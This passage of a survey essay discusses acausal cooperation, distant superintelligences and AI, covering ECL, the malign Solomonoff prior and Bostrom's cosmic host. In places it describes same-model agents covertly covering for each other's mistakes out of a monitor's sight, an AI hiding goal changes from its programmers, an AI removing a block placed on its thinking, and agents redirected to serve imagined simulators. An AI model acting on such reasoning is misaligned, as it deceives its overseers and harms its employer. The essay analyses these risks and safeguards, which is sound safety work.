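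An agent's knowledge of others can break the correlation between its choice and theirs. Oesterheld imagines that a postal worker with a nearly perfect record tells a player in Hofstadter's game that 18 of the other 19 will keep their $5. The player's own choice is then no longer evidence about the others' choices, so even a player who follows EDT keeps the money. If every player hears such a forecast, almost everyone keeps the $5, and they all end up poorer than if the postal worker had said nothing. An AI with an excellent model of distant agents would be in the same position, and the more it knew about them, the less evidence its own choice would provide about theirs.

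The usual remedy is "updatelessness", following the policy one would have committed to before learning the awkward fact. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. After tails, paying only loses the agent $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. So whether knowledge of the wider universe makes an agent more or less cooperative may depend on a feature of its decision rule that no developer deliberately chose.

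### What distant agents want, and how to share

To help distant agents, an agent has to guess what they value. Oesterheld suggests that studying biological and cultural evolution gives at least weak evidence about which values tend to arise. The relevant values are those about what happens where the helping agent is. Nobody on Earth can help aliens enjoy ice cream, but people could act on the aliens' preference for Earth to contain more art or less pain. Broad guesses are safer than specific ones. An agent could reasonably bet that many others prefer less suffering, but it would have no good reason to make green triangles in case some distant agent finds them funny.

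The agents must then settle on the same compromise without communicating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. The cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions; otherwise, some change would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. The weights are hard to choose. An agent that likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla has the same preferences whether its utilities are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100, but in an unweighted sum the larger numbers would outweigh everyone else's. Putting all the utility functions on a common scale removes that problem but can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated.

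Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. Its advantage is that agents might converge on it independently, because it follows from a few plausible axioms. But it requires knowing what would happen without a deal, and this is unclear in ECL because the agents never negotiate. Without a deal, every agent could pursue its own values, or every agent could do whatever would most improve its bargaining position. The second reading reintroduces something like threats, and can leave some agents worse off than if each had pursued its own values.

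Some of the cooperators may also break away if they can do better by compromising only among themselves, which makes the larger bargain unstable. Treutlein proves that a stable bargain always exists if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others, and if outsiders respond to a breakaway group in the way that is worst for it, short of making threats. If the outsiders instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable bargain.

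Requiring all the agents to be rational doesn't narrow the choice either. Treutlein uses the concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action that is best given what that action is evidence for. An outcome qualifies if it leaves some agents better off than uncoordinated behaviour would and none worse off. An ideally rational agent could therefore know that it should cooperate and still have an enormous range of ways to do it.

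*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* proposes a way round this. Each agent could commit to doing its best for the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, then work out the details from its local circumstances. This is sensible but incomplete, because combining values requires weighting them, and the agents couldn't agree on the weights. The guide also mentions unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant.

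### Infinite populations

If the universe is infinite, adding up the value of each option can no longer rank them. Suppose that infinitely many copies of an agent each save ten lives if the agent takes one box, and one life each if it takes both. In ordinary arithmetic both totals are the same infinity, so EDT has no preference. MacAskill and colleagues note that at least one leading account of infinite ethics restores the sensible answer, which is to take one box. Other proposals are to compare totals over an expanding region of space, to discount some locations in a principled way, or to use a number system in which infinities can differ in size.

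Infinity is a bigger problem for defenders of ECL than for their opponents, though the defenders say it is a problem for everyone. A causal decision theorist's choices change only a finite part of the universe, so they can compare two options by ignoring everything the options have in common. An evidential decision theorist can't make the comparison finite in this way, because their choices are correlated with differences in infinitely many places.

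### Ordinary norms

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems relevant to acausal trade, thinks it would be duller than the exotic bargains or blackmail between two superintelligences that much writing on the subject imagines. He argues that civilisations could reach agreement more efficiently by writing out arguments or proofs about one another than by running nested simulations. It would also be more efficient for a civilisation to work out which rules a great many others would accept than to bargain with one partner at a time, and those rules are likely to be simple.

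Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing them. Boundaries here include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. One of his examples is that a company should not have unrestricted access to another company's bank accounts. On this view, a factory agent that thought hard about distant civilisations might conclude that it should leave its suppliers' money alone, which is roughly what its developers wanted.

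The claim that simple, general norms would be easier to agree on than paperclips is persuasive. The case for boundaries in particular is only a sketch, and an agent powerful enough to cross any boundary unpunished has less to gain from a rule against it. Critch does not expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and says that they do not solve the problem of AI safety. (Whether a superintelligence would defer to norms that other civilisations had already set is a further question.)

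### What an agent would do differently on Earth

The theory predicts no change in behavior for an agent that has narrow goals or follows causal decision theory. If an agent cares about the whole universe and lets correlations guide its decisions, the predicted change could be anything from negligible to total.

Oesterheld considers the extreme case of perfectly correlated agents in identical situations and finds that each should give everyone else's values the same weight as its own. Offered a gain of 1 for its own values or 1.01 for a stranger's, such an agent should choose the stranger's. In other cases, the gains from cooperation can depend on how common agents think rival goals are. Suppose that *x* units of resources in a region produce √*x* units of value for a goal there, so each extra unit adds less, and that each agent has one unit of resources. If each agent thinks that half the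 agents elsewhere share its goal and half have a single rival goal, they should all split their resources evenly, and each goal gains about 41%. If each side thinks that only 10% of the others have the rival goal, the best symmetrical bargain gives the rival about 1.2% of the resources, for a gain of about 0.6%. Treutlein finds the same pattern in a model with these returns, where the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the agents' belief in one another. The gains fall more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster.

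The direction in which ECL would change an agent's behavior is a little clearer than the size of the change. An agent persuaded by ECL should serve other values when it can do so at little sacrifice to its own, prefer ordinary cooperation to conflict, and keep options open while it learns what others want. It should put less effort into spreading its own values, because spreading them is evidence that rivals are spreading theirs.

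How this cooperation would affect humans is less clear. An AI that could take over might spare them because many evolved species elsewhere would value a thriving civilisation, and because sparing them would use few resources. But the theory gives humans no special claim for having made the AI or living near it. Their values count in the compromise to the extent that cooperating agents somewhere hold similar ones. If most cooperators are AIs with different values, the compromise might favour using the same land for something else. Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the field, which lists work done partly at the centre, says that ECL is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

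The same reasoning gives a firmer prediction about instances of one AI model on Earth. Oesterheld expects it to matter little between people, whose decisions correlate weakly and who usually have better evidence about one another, but two instances of one model are far more alike than two people. Suppose the factory's budget agent and the agent that audits it run on the same model, and each would do better if neither reported the other's mistakes than if both did. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two EDT agents would cover for each other whenever they expected to choose alike more than 71% of the time. They could do this without sending messages that a monitor could intercept, and it would harm their employer.

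## Whether thinking about distant superintelligences could corrupt an agent's beliefs or goals

An agent that wants to cooperate with distant minds, or to resist their threats, first has to model them. Arbital's article on the subject treats the modelling itself as a hazard. It is about superintelligences, minds that far exceed human ability in virtually every domain, and it lists four things that could go wrong if an early AI thought about them:

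- **A hostile mind inside the AI.** To predict a hostile superintelligence, the AI might in effect run one, which could then find a way to take over its host.
- **Shifted beliefs.** The AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and that the true causes of its experiences are whatever the simulator wants them to be.
- **Blackmail.** The AI might predict that a distant paperclip maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.
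- **Harm to minds inside the model.** A detailed enough model of an alien civilisation might contain sentient beings, whom the AI could hurt or delete. Arbital's word for this is "mindcrime".

A hostile mind could break out, or a sentient one suffer, only if the AI modeled it in extreme detail. The factory agent can predict that a supplier will raise its prices without running a copy of the supplier's brain, and an AI could probably answer most questions about aliens with no more detail than that. Blackmail requires a less detailed model, but a blackmailer has little reason to threaten an agent that reliably refuses to give in.

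In the discussion below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the idea of a hostile mind inside the AI "really unconcerning". He thought it would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens was the best way to build a powerful AI. He added that an AI with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so the outcome would depend on whether it could judge its own robustness, a problem developers have to solve anyway. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a very capable AI designed to use only a fraction of its ability. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller than its host and still win, because its own abilities would not be restricted. This is a fair answer for an AI of that design, though it still assumes that the AI would build a working superintelligence in order to think about one.

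### Changing an AI's most probable environment

The worry about shifted beliefs has received much more attention. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* applies it to an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers want. Such an AI has to work out who typed the text on its screen and what they meant, rather than just obey the text, so its goal refers to the causes of its sense data.

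Suppose the factory agent has this goal and receives the typed instruction "keep the accounts honest". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent reasons that some distant superintelligence would like to control what happens on Earth and in the space around it.
2. It predicts that this superintelligence will run a million copies of it, each of which receives the same instruction and can't tell itself from the original.
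3. It counts the copies and concludes that it is almost certainly one of them.
4. If so, the superintelligence caused the typed instruction, and "the programmers" are the superintelligence.
5. The agent works out what the superintelligence wants, and does it.

The agent has changed its mind about who it works for, but its goal is still to do what the programmers want. Nobody has tampered with its code or offered it a reward, whereas in anthropic capture the simulators did offer one.

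The superintelligence can harm the agent only through the agent's own model of it, because no signal passes between them. An agent that never builds the model is therefore safe. The superintelligence has a reason to run the copies only if it thinks its choice is correlated with what the agent's model predicts. Logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, allow this reasoning. The superintelligence would prefer to have the agent expect the copies without actually running them, but an agent with a good enough model would predict that they won't be run.

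The scheme could yield far more resources than it uses. Suppose running the copies takes the resources of one star and works on one young civilisation in a million, each of which would otherwise go on to control a billion stars. On average, the superintelligence gains a thousand stars for each one it uses.

According to Arbital, the attack should be expected to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

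- The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data as a physical part of the world that might exist in several places.
- It expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- Beliefs about the environment are enough to redirect its goals.

Developers have the most control over the last condition. For example, the factory agent could also be required to stop whenever a particular switch is set to "off". A theory about aliens can't change that setting, because a person on Earth controls the switch.

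One critic on LessWrong objected that an agent which takes one distant simulator seriously should take countless others seriously too, and since they want incompatible things, it's hard to see how the agent would know what to do. But disagreement among the simulators doesn't return control to the human programmers. According to Matolcsi (2024), *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, the simulators would all still like humans to hand power to an AI that estimates the whole range of simulators' values and serves them.

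### Whether the belief would be a mistake

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, thought that an agent could learn from its errors that it is not in a simulation. He distinguished two cases. In the first, an AI might make a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people could limit the damage by correcting them. He warned that this would still be difficult, since every prediction system could make the same error at once and keep making it until a person intervened. In the second, the AI might be 99.999% sure that it was in a simulation and make tens of thousands of errors. He called this a failure of learning, because after the hundredth wrong prediction the AI should have learned the general principle that it is not in a simulation.

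Casper's point about agents that see no sign of intervention applies here. An agent that expected visible interference on half of all days would fall from 99.999% confidence to below 50% after 17 days without any. If it instead expected the simulator to wait for one decisive moment, it would learn nothing from those days.

Yudkowsky questioned whether the belief was mistaken. Simulating an early AI would take a superintelligence very little compute, so if the AI could be fooled only when it correctly predicted millions of copies, he expected the superintelligence to make them. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail, because the belief would be true.

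Christiano replied that calling such beliefs "true" or "false" presupposes too much philosophy. He thinks the AI's mistake comes earlier, when it gives equal weight to every observer it might be. Other ways of learning don't do this. AIXI, an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, weighs many predictors against each other, and some fairly simple ones give no weight to the simulation argument. If such a predictor starts with a millionth of the total weight, no number of copies can make AIXI more than about 99.9999% sure that it is simulated. The predictor also gains weight whenever the others wrongly predict an intervention.

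Yudkowsky seems right that a safeguard shouldn't depend on the copies being imaginary. But the people who build the factory agent only need the one in the factory to work for them, and a habit of assuming that it is in the factory would achieve this whether or not the copies exist. They don't need to settle what most of the copies should believe. Christiano's reply shows that ordinary training would tend to produce this habit, at least for decisions whose results people can check. The reply is less reassuring about a single enormous decision unlike anything in training.

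Christiano also thought the subject was a poor use of attention for now. He endorsed thinking about weird failures, but sympathised with AI researchers who considered them a distraction while more ordinary failures remained unsolved. He argued that if safety researchers keep raising concerns that sound crazy, those concerns need to be solid, or nobody will listen when one is real. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't raise this concern first.

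### Simple universes and the Solomonoff prior

A related argument reaches a similar conclusion without starting from an agent that thinks about aliens. Before it has any evidence, a predictor needs some way of weighting hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior weights them by simplicity. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(*p*), so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence *x* is the total weight of the programs that print it:

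M(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*).

A predictor that has seen 0101 compares M(01010) with M(01011) to decide whether 0 or 1 is more likely to come next.

In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior is "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument by considering programs that predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and then locates the keyboard in it. The second could well be shorter, because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the room is in now, and the prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast what the person types.

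If the other universe has very simple laws, "run that universe and read off this spot" might be a short way to describe a complicated sequence, perhaps even the shortest. Xu compares this to a programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to type one command, with its letters repeated, that passes the rest of the text to an ordinary interpreter.

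The inhabitants of that universe would then control part of the prediction. They could predict accurately for years so that their program isn't ruled out, then broadcast something false when the person using the prior is about to make an important decision. Xu argues that the program needs no extra instruction specifying when to turn dishonest, because the inhabitants think of the strategy themselves.

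Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such inhabitants, and that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. But the honest program also has to account for those million bytes, so the relevant comparison is between the bits needed to specify the extra universe and the bits its inhabitants save by being selective. They can ignore worlds where nobody uses a version of the prior that favours them, which Xu thinks makes the worlds they do target a million to a billion times likelier. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which adds another factor of 1,000. Together these factors save 30 to 40 bits, but specifying even a 10-byte universe takes 80. If the two programs otherwise need the same number of bits, the honest one still has about a trillion times the weight.

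So the argument needs a larger saving in bits, and Wyeth (2025) suggests a possible source in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Observations could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program needs some bits to specify that they come from a thinking being on an inhabited planet. A program that simulates another universe can leave out most of these bits, because that universe's inhabitants only care about influencing decision-makers. Wyeth, a former sceptic, can't tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the extra universe.

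### The critics

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer the argument as it applies to AI systems that learn to imitate people. They state the malign hypothesis as the claim that intelligent beings picked an important and exploitable world at random and broadcast data from it. They propose a rival hypothesis that the data comes from an important and exploitable world picked at random. The rival makes the same honest predictions and should be simpler because it leaves out the beings. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

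A defender has to claim that "important and exploitable world" takes many bits to define directly, but that evolved beings arrive at the idea on their own. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano also argues that these beings can make their data unusually easy to read. They could write it in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe, which a program could find using fewer bits than it would need to find one camera on Earth. Cohen objected that the beings can't know which feature of their universe a program will read, however intelligent they are. Christiano answered that they can try many features at once and skip the ones they can't control. Neither convinced the other, and nobody has calculated how many bits are involved.

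The blogger nostalgebraist makes a different objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone using it, and they can't work out how to use their influence over it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical substitute. But a practical method has to favour programs that run fast, and a program that simulates an entire universe to predict what someone types is extremely slow, so the beings would have no influence on it.

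A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals make officials trust an adviser without simulating the whole government. This is a good answer to the point about simulation, but it leaves the point about speed mostly unanswered. Xu mentions a version of the prior that penalises slow programs, and reports AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that it might not be enough, because a fast search can still find and run a slower, goal-directed program.

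The argument is also limited in what it can show about real systems because the prior is uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that no AI system could use the prior, and that its predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of machine for measuring program length. Versions based on different machines converge as data accumulates, and computable approximations exist. But convergence offers little protection against a hypothesis designed to predict perfectly for years and then be wrong once.

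A reviewer of Xu's post thought the focus on Solomonoff induction was misleading. The reviewer argued that the attack threatens any AI that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can work out which civilisations tend to arise and what they want. Any capable agent will have the first and third traits, so the reviewer hoped to change the second. An agent that thinks of itself as one physical object among many finds it less surprising that it observes the world from inside a robot, and has less need of a simulator to explain it.

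Most people who take the argument seriously still don't expect it to matter soon. Wyeth says the other universe would need simple laws, intelligent life that evolves early, a lot of spare computing power, and inhabitants who care about universes they will never see. He guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. Matolcsi says probably none of it matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

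### Asking about stakes as well as probabilities

Matolcsi's own version drops the Solomonoff prior but keeps the copies. Humanity asks an honest superintelligent oracle which choice its president will approve of ten years later: going to war with some aliens or giving in to them. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle decides that it is probably in one of many low-compute simulations run by civilisations whose values resemble the aliens' more than ours. In those simulations the president will appear to approve only if the oracle recommends giving in, so it does.

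The oracle answered the question correctly according to its own beliefs, but Matolcsi thinks the humans asked the wrong question. They wanted the advice that would do the most good, which depends on how much is at stake in each case as well as how likely it is. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for each real one, and the real decision affects a million planets while each simulated decision affects resources worth one planet. The oracle is 99.9% likely to be in a simulation, but the real decision still matters a thousand times more than all the simulated ones combined, so an adviser that weighed the stakes would recommend war.

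This remedy works well for an agent that already knows what it values, but it is much less help to the factory agent, whose goal is to do what the programmers want. That agent can't tell which case has the higher stakes until it knows whose wishes count, which the copies have put in doubt. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* makes the same point about any AI that learns its values by watching people. The post discusses giving the AI a fixed measure of importance instead, but gives a pessimistic assessment because aliens could exploit any mistake in the measure. For example, they could give their fake Earths control of a region of space that the measure wrongly rates as valuable.

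### Forbidding the thought

Arbital advises keeping the first advanced AI from thinking about aliens, which would remove all four dangers if it worked. The advice doesn't cover what the article calls a Sovereign, an AI that acts autonomously in the world on a full set of values.

Christiano thought that trying to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine was futile. He was much more optimistic about straightforward ways to stop those thoughts from doing harm. It is also hard to specify which thoughts to forbid. *Some problems with making induction benign* raises the possibility that aliens build real planets as "zoos" and use hidden nanobots to interfere at important moments. An AI on such a planet could be deceived without being simulated, so a ban on simulation hypotheses would not cover this case.

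*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that blocking an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences could be self-defeating. The post imagines an AI that is slightly smarter than its makers, has one limited task, and sincerely wants to serve them. The AI notices that its thoughts drift off the subject whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences. Its makers probably installed the block to protect it, but an alien superintelligence impersonating them would want the same block. The AI removes the block to be sure it is serving the right people, and then faces the subject unprepared. The post recommends giving the AI a sound "logical immune system" instead, though its author admits to having no idea how to do so.

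The story is only one scenario, and it assumes an AI that can inspect and alter its own thinking. The AI must also treat an odd gap in its thoughts as grounds for suspicion, when it might instead ask people about it. Still, the story illustrates a real difference between an AI that has never had reason to think about aliens and one that could think about them but is blocked from doing so. Ignorance might protect a narrow system that only models pumps and invoices. A language model has already read the arguments, so its developers would have to add the block, and it would have to keep working as the model got better at noticing it.

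Nobody can say in general what robustness would consist of, but developers can already implement parts of it. They can give an agent frequent feedback from people who can see what happened, set off an alarm if it starts reasoning about who might be simulating it, and require a signal from a physical switch before any drastic action. The switch requirement works regardless of who the agent believes its programmers are, as long as the agent can't bypass the switch.

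## Whether a superintelligence would follow norms set by other civilisations

Bostrom has described how an AI with sound beliefs might conclude that more advanced civilisations have norms and that it has good reason to respect them. This differs from the malfunction in which an AI serves distant minds because it mistakes them for its programmers. He sketched the idea in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a set of numbered notes on the nature of morality, and developed it in the 2024 draft *AI creation and the cosmic host*.

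### Why there might be a cosmic host

Bostrom thinks there is probably a cosmic host, meaning whoever's preferences dominate at the largest scale, because one could exist in several ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories also predict other universes. If humans live in a simulation, somebody is running it. A god would also qualify, as would a superintelligence that humans build later. Bostrom's argument doesn't require other civilisations in the observable universe, and he grants that there may well be none.

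Having several routes raises the probability that at least one is real. Someone who gave three independent routes a 30% chance each would put that probability at about 66%. But the routes lead to very different hosts. A simulator could switch the Earth off, while a civilisation in another universe could never physically affect it. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a post on how language models respond to prompts about cosmic norms, reports that a model raised a related objection in debate, which was that deferring to simulators needs an entirely different justification from deferring to aliens.

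Bostrom offers both prudential and moral reasons to respect the host's norms. The prudential reason is that the host may be able to affect things we care about, and may do so according to how we behave. The first moral reason is that cosmic norms might be part of morality, as the top layer of a structure that also includes the norms of families, professions and countries. Courtesy might also require us to respect them, as it requires a guest to follow house rules. Finally, if there are objective moral truths, minds far beyond ours in every other subject have probably understood them better than we have.

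Bostrom concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely, respects the cosmic host's norms and doesn't insist on having its own way.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom writes in outline and doesn't set out his assumptions as a list. The argument seems to need at least five, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced minds elsewhere are rational.
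2. They can coordinate with one another.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos, including in places they don't control.
4. Those preferences bind us morally, or give us a prudential reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

One argument that other civilisations would be rational is that they could not build starships or superintelligent computers without being good at choosing means to achieve their ends. However, *Imagining the Alien* (2026) suggests that intelligence may be common in the universe but have evolved very differently from ours. Engineering skill is also weak evidence about how a mind bargains or which decision theory it follows, since even human philosophers, who are good at reasoning, disagree about Newcomb's problem.

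The claim that civilisations coordinate internally is easier to defend than the claim that they coordinate with each other. A civilisation that can't restrain its own subgroups may not survive its own technology, so the old ones have probably learned to do it. They could still disagree with each other, and Bostrom allows that members of the host might work at cross purposes. But he points out that two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting. This shows that enemies can favour the same rule, but not that the arbitrator they want exists.

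A civilisation might have cosmic preferences because it cares about welfare wherever it occurs. It might also care how humans act because some third party is modelling humans and will respond to its predictions about them. Bostrom suggests that failures to align AI might push systems towards similar preferences across much of the cosmos. But similar preferences can still conflict. For example, if every superintelligence wants high reward for itself, building another one with the same preference does nothing for the others.

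Bostrom's argument is weakest where it moves from the host's preferences to the host's authority over us. He compares our position to sharing a sleeping compartment with passengers who have all asked to keep the window open, and to moving to a country whose laws we had no part in making. But nobody has heard a request from the host, and humans haven't immigrated anywhere. The argument that the host knows more than we do is stronger, though it is in tension with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence can understand morality perfectly and not care about it, the host's norms may be poor evidence of what is right.

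A superintelligence would be better than humans at discovering these norms, because it could better work out which civilisations tend to arise and what they would agree on. Critch writes in *acausal normalcy* that civilisations would probably avoid norms that newcomers couldn't discover in time. But reasoning alone may not establish who exists, and the norms also depend on how the host weighs its members' wishes. Bostrom mentions "one civilization one vote" and "one joule of free energy one vote" as possible rules. A few huge civilisations could lose every vote under the first rule and win every vote under the second.

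### How norms could form

Neighbouring civilisations could develop norms much as people do, by dealing with each other repeatedly and remembering who broke an agreement. Distance makes this slow. If two civilisations are 1,000 light years apart, exchanging an accusation and a reply takes 2,000 years, and neither can inspect much beyond their shared border. Such norms won't form if one side is strong enough to dictate terms, or if no other civilisation is close enough to meet.

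There may well be no old civilisation near Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that once AI can design, build and repair space probes, a civilisation can send out a few with little effort as insurance against extinction. If old civilisations were common nearby, some of their probes should have arrived. The lack of detected probes could mean that they are sparse or too faint to detect, or that every civilisation refrains from sending them. The paper favours the explanation that no such civilisation arose close enough, because this doesn't require many independent societies to show the same restraint.

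A civilisation can also influence places it doesn't control, for instance through acausal trade. Bostrom compares indirect influence to an office where a worker answers only to a junior manager but should still keep track of what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react. Influence fails if the outsiders care only about their own region, if the civilisation can't predict what they will do, or if they have no reason to trust its promises. A strong civilisation may also choose conquest over persuasion if conquest takes fewer resources.

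Finally, civilisations that never interact might adopt the same rules through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), unless they reason too differently or correlate mainly with others who share their values. Even if they do cooperate this way, the result might not be norms. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, suggested in the comments on *acausal normalcy* that each civilisation might work out its values and then merge them with everyone else's into a single utility function. He added that most participants might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations built by accident, which would make the result even harder to predict. Critch answered that merging is risky because a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. The parties would therefore first need rules about whether and how to merge. That seems right, but rules that protect AIs from each other during a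 merger wouldn't necessarily protect humans.

### Civilisations that hide, sleep or stay at home

A civilisation helps to make cosmic norms only if it is interested in what other civilisations do. People trying to explain why humans see no aliens have proposed several kinds of civilisation that might lack this interest.

Some civilisations might hide. The Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike it at once. Every civilisation then has a reason to keep quiet, even without any agreement to do so. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows how much the case for striking depends on whether an unseen party might intervene. In one example, a civilisation has located a neighbour that is certain to attack it. If no unseen party acts, the civilisation can expect to last 2.63 time steps out of three by striking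 and 1.91 by doing nothing. But an unseen party might punish the strike, or protect a civilisation that held back. Striking is the better choice whatever else the civilisation believes only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 44.5%. With 200 later steps instead of two, that limit falls to 3.9%.

Dam proves that the limit for striking is below 50%, unless the civilisation knows that every other course would destroy it. Without further assumptions, the limit for collaborating is also below 50%, since unseen parties could punish that too. But if a civilisation knows its neighbour completely and expects no help from strangers, the limit for collaborating can approach 100%. The result undermines confident arguments for striking first and gives limited support to cooperation, but it doesn't show that a norm against attack exists.

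Other civilisations might be dormant. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that a civilisation could do up to about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy if it waited more than a trillion years, because erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature and the universe is cooling. Such a civilisation would expand early, secure its territory and then become dormant. It would still have to keep rivals out, and either limit how far young civilisations inside its territory could develop or eventually bring them into its system. It might therefore have one very clear rule against wasting the resources it is saving.

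Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physics behind this proposal because the universe is full of systems besides the background radiation of space that can absorb a computer's waste entropy. They conclude that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting before it has taken over and used up all the matter it can reach. On their account, the cooling of the universe is a further reason to expand. If they are right, old civilisations are more likely to be competing for territory than sleeping.

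A third possibility is that civilisations stay near home. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so civilisations either expand slowly or expand quickly and collapse. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) replies that this explains why we see no other civilisations only if none ever manages to send a single colony ship, or if all the lasting ones choose never to. This is a strong objection to the idea that every civilisation stays near home, but many still could.

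Some civilisations might also be able to influence others but not care to. Suppose that out of 100 advanced civilisations, 60 hide, sleep or stay at home, 30 are indifferent, and ten agree on a rule for everyone. If the preferences of those ten dominate, they are the host by Bostrom's definition. They may be able to reward and punish, which gives others a prudential reason to follow the rule. But their agreement is poor evidence that the rule is morally right, because they are the ten civilisations most eager to influence others.

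### Following a norm or submitting to force

A norm is a standard that members of a group mostly keep because they expect each other to keep it and to hold violators to account. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is a command. The factory agent and its suppliers are following a norm if they all pay their bills within 30 days because anyone who pays late loses credit with the rest. The agent is obeying a command if it pays for steel a year in advance because the only available supplier demands it.

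Bostrom himself raises the problem that his account comes close to saying the strong may do as they like, since powerful parties have more say in forming norms and a slightly idealised version of those norms determines what is moral. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for example when one faction of an elite makes a deal with the wider population to defeat another faction. Powerful parties who care about the weak can also use their influence or resources to help them. These are grounds for hope, but the weak would still depend on the motives of the strong and on conflicts among them.

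The distinction matters less to an agent that is only trying to avoid punishment. But a policy of obeying whoever is strongest would invite blackmail. Refusing to comply works better against a distant civilisation than against a simulator, which can end the world without losing anything.

### What a good cosmic citizen would do

Bostrom guesses that the norms include avoiding harm to things the host probably cares about, cooperating where everyone can gain, contributing resources to a common pool, and being modest and willing to learn. He gives the example of rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed indoors, which takes little effort as a way of cooperating with the unknown and doesn't oblige anyone to devote their life to saving insects. Critch's candidate is respect for boundaries. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *acausal normalcy* proposes reducing suffering, which few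 moral philosophies oppose.

These guesses agree in easy cases but conflict in hard ones. If a superintelligence found a planet full of suffering whose inhabitants refuse all visitors, it would have to choose between relieving the suffering and respecting the boundary. Similarly, collecting resources for the common pool may mean taking over regions that some members of the host would rather leave alone.

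If the theory is read as advice to show restraint, it predicts that a superintelligence would take a small share of resources, avoid irreversible actions and wait for better information. Bostrom notes that, in the extreme case, a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

The same theory can also support moving quickly. Bostrom argues that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would understand cosmic norms better than humans do and have far more power to act on them. The host might therefore dislike delays that make it more likely that nobody ever builds one. Bostrom argues that a six-month worldwide moratorium is more likely to become permanent than a six-month pause that a leading developer takes voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms. The developer's pause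 tends to end by itself because competitors will eventually catch up, but during a moratorium public attitudes may harden and the agencies enforcing it may grow stronger. An AI research agent that accepted this argument might speed up work on its successor.

Setting aside the chance of building a superintelligence at all, Bostrom is much less sure whether the host would prefer one built sooner or later. It isn't even clear that the host would want humans to solve the alignment problem. If most of its members are AIs that came from alignment failures and share one goal, they might welcome another failure. If such failures produce AIs with goals that conflict and require many resources, the host would have reason to prefer an aligned AI that is easier to satisfy.

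The theory makes no definite prediction without further assumptions about the host. In ordinary work, an honest and cooperative cosmic citizen would behave much like the agent its developers were trying to build. It would behave differently only when the developers' instructions conflicted with what it believed the host wanted, and nobody can predict what it would believe. This uncertainty also creates a security problem, which *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* reports under the name "False God Exploit". Anyone who could convince a deferential agent that they spoke for the host could control it.

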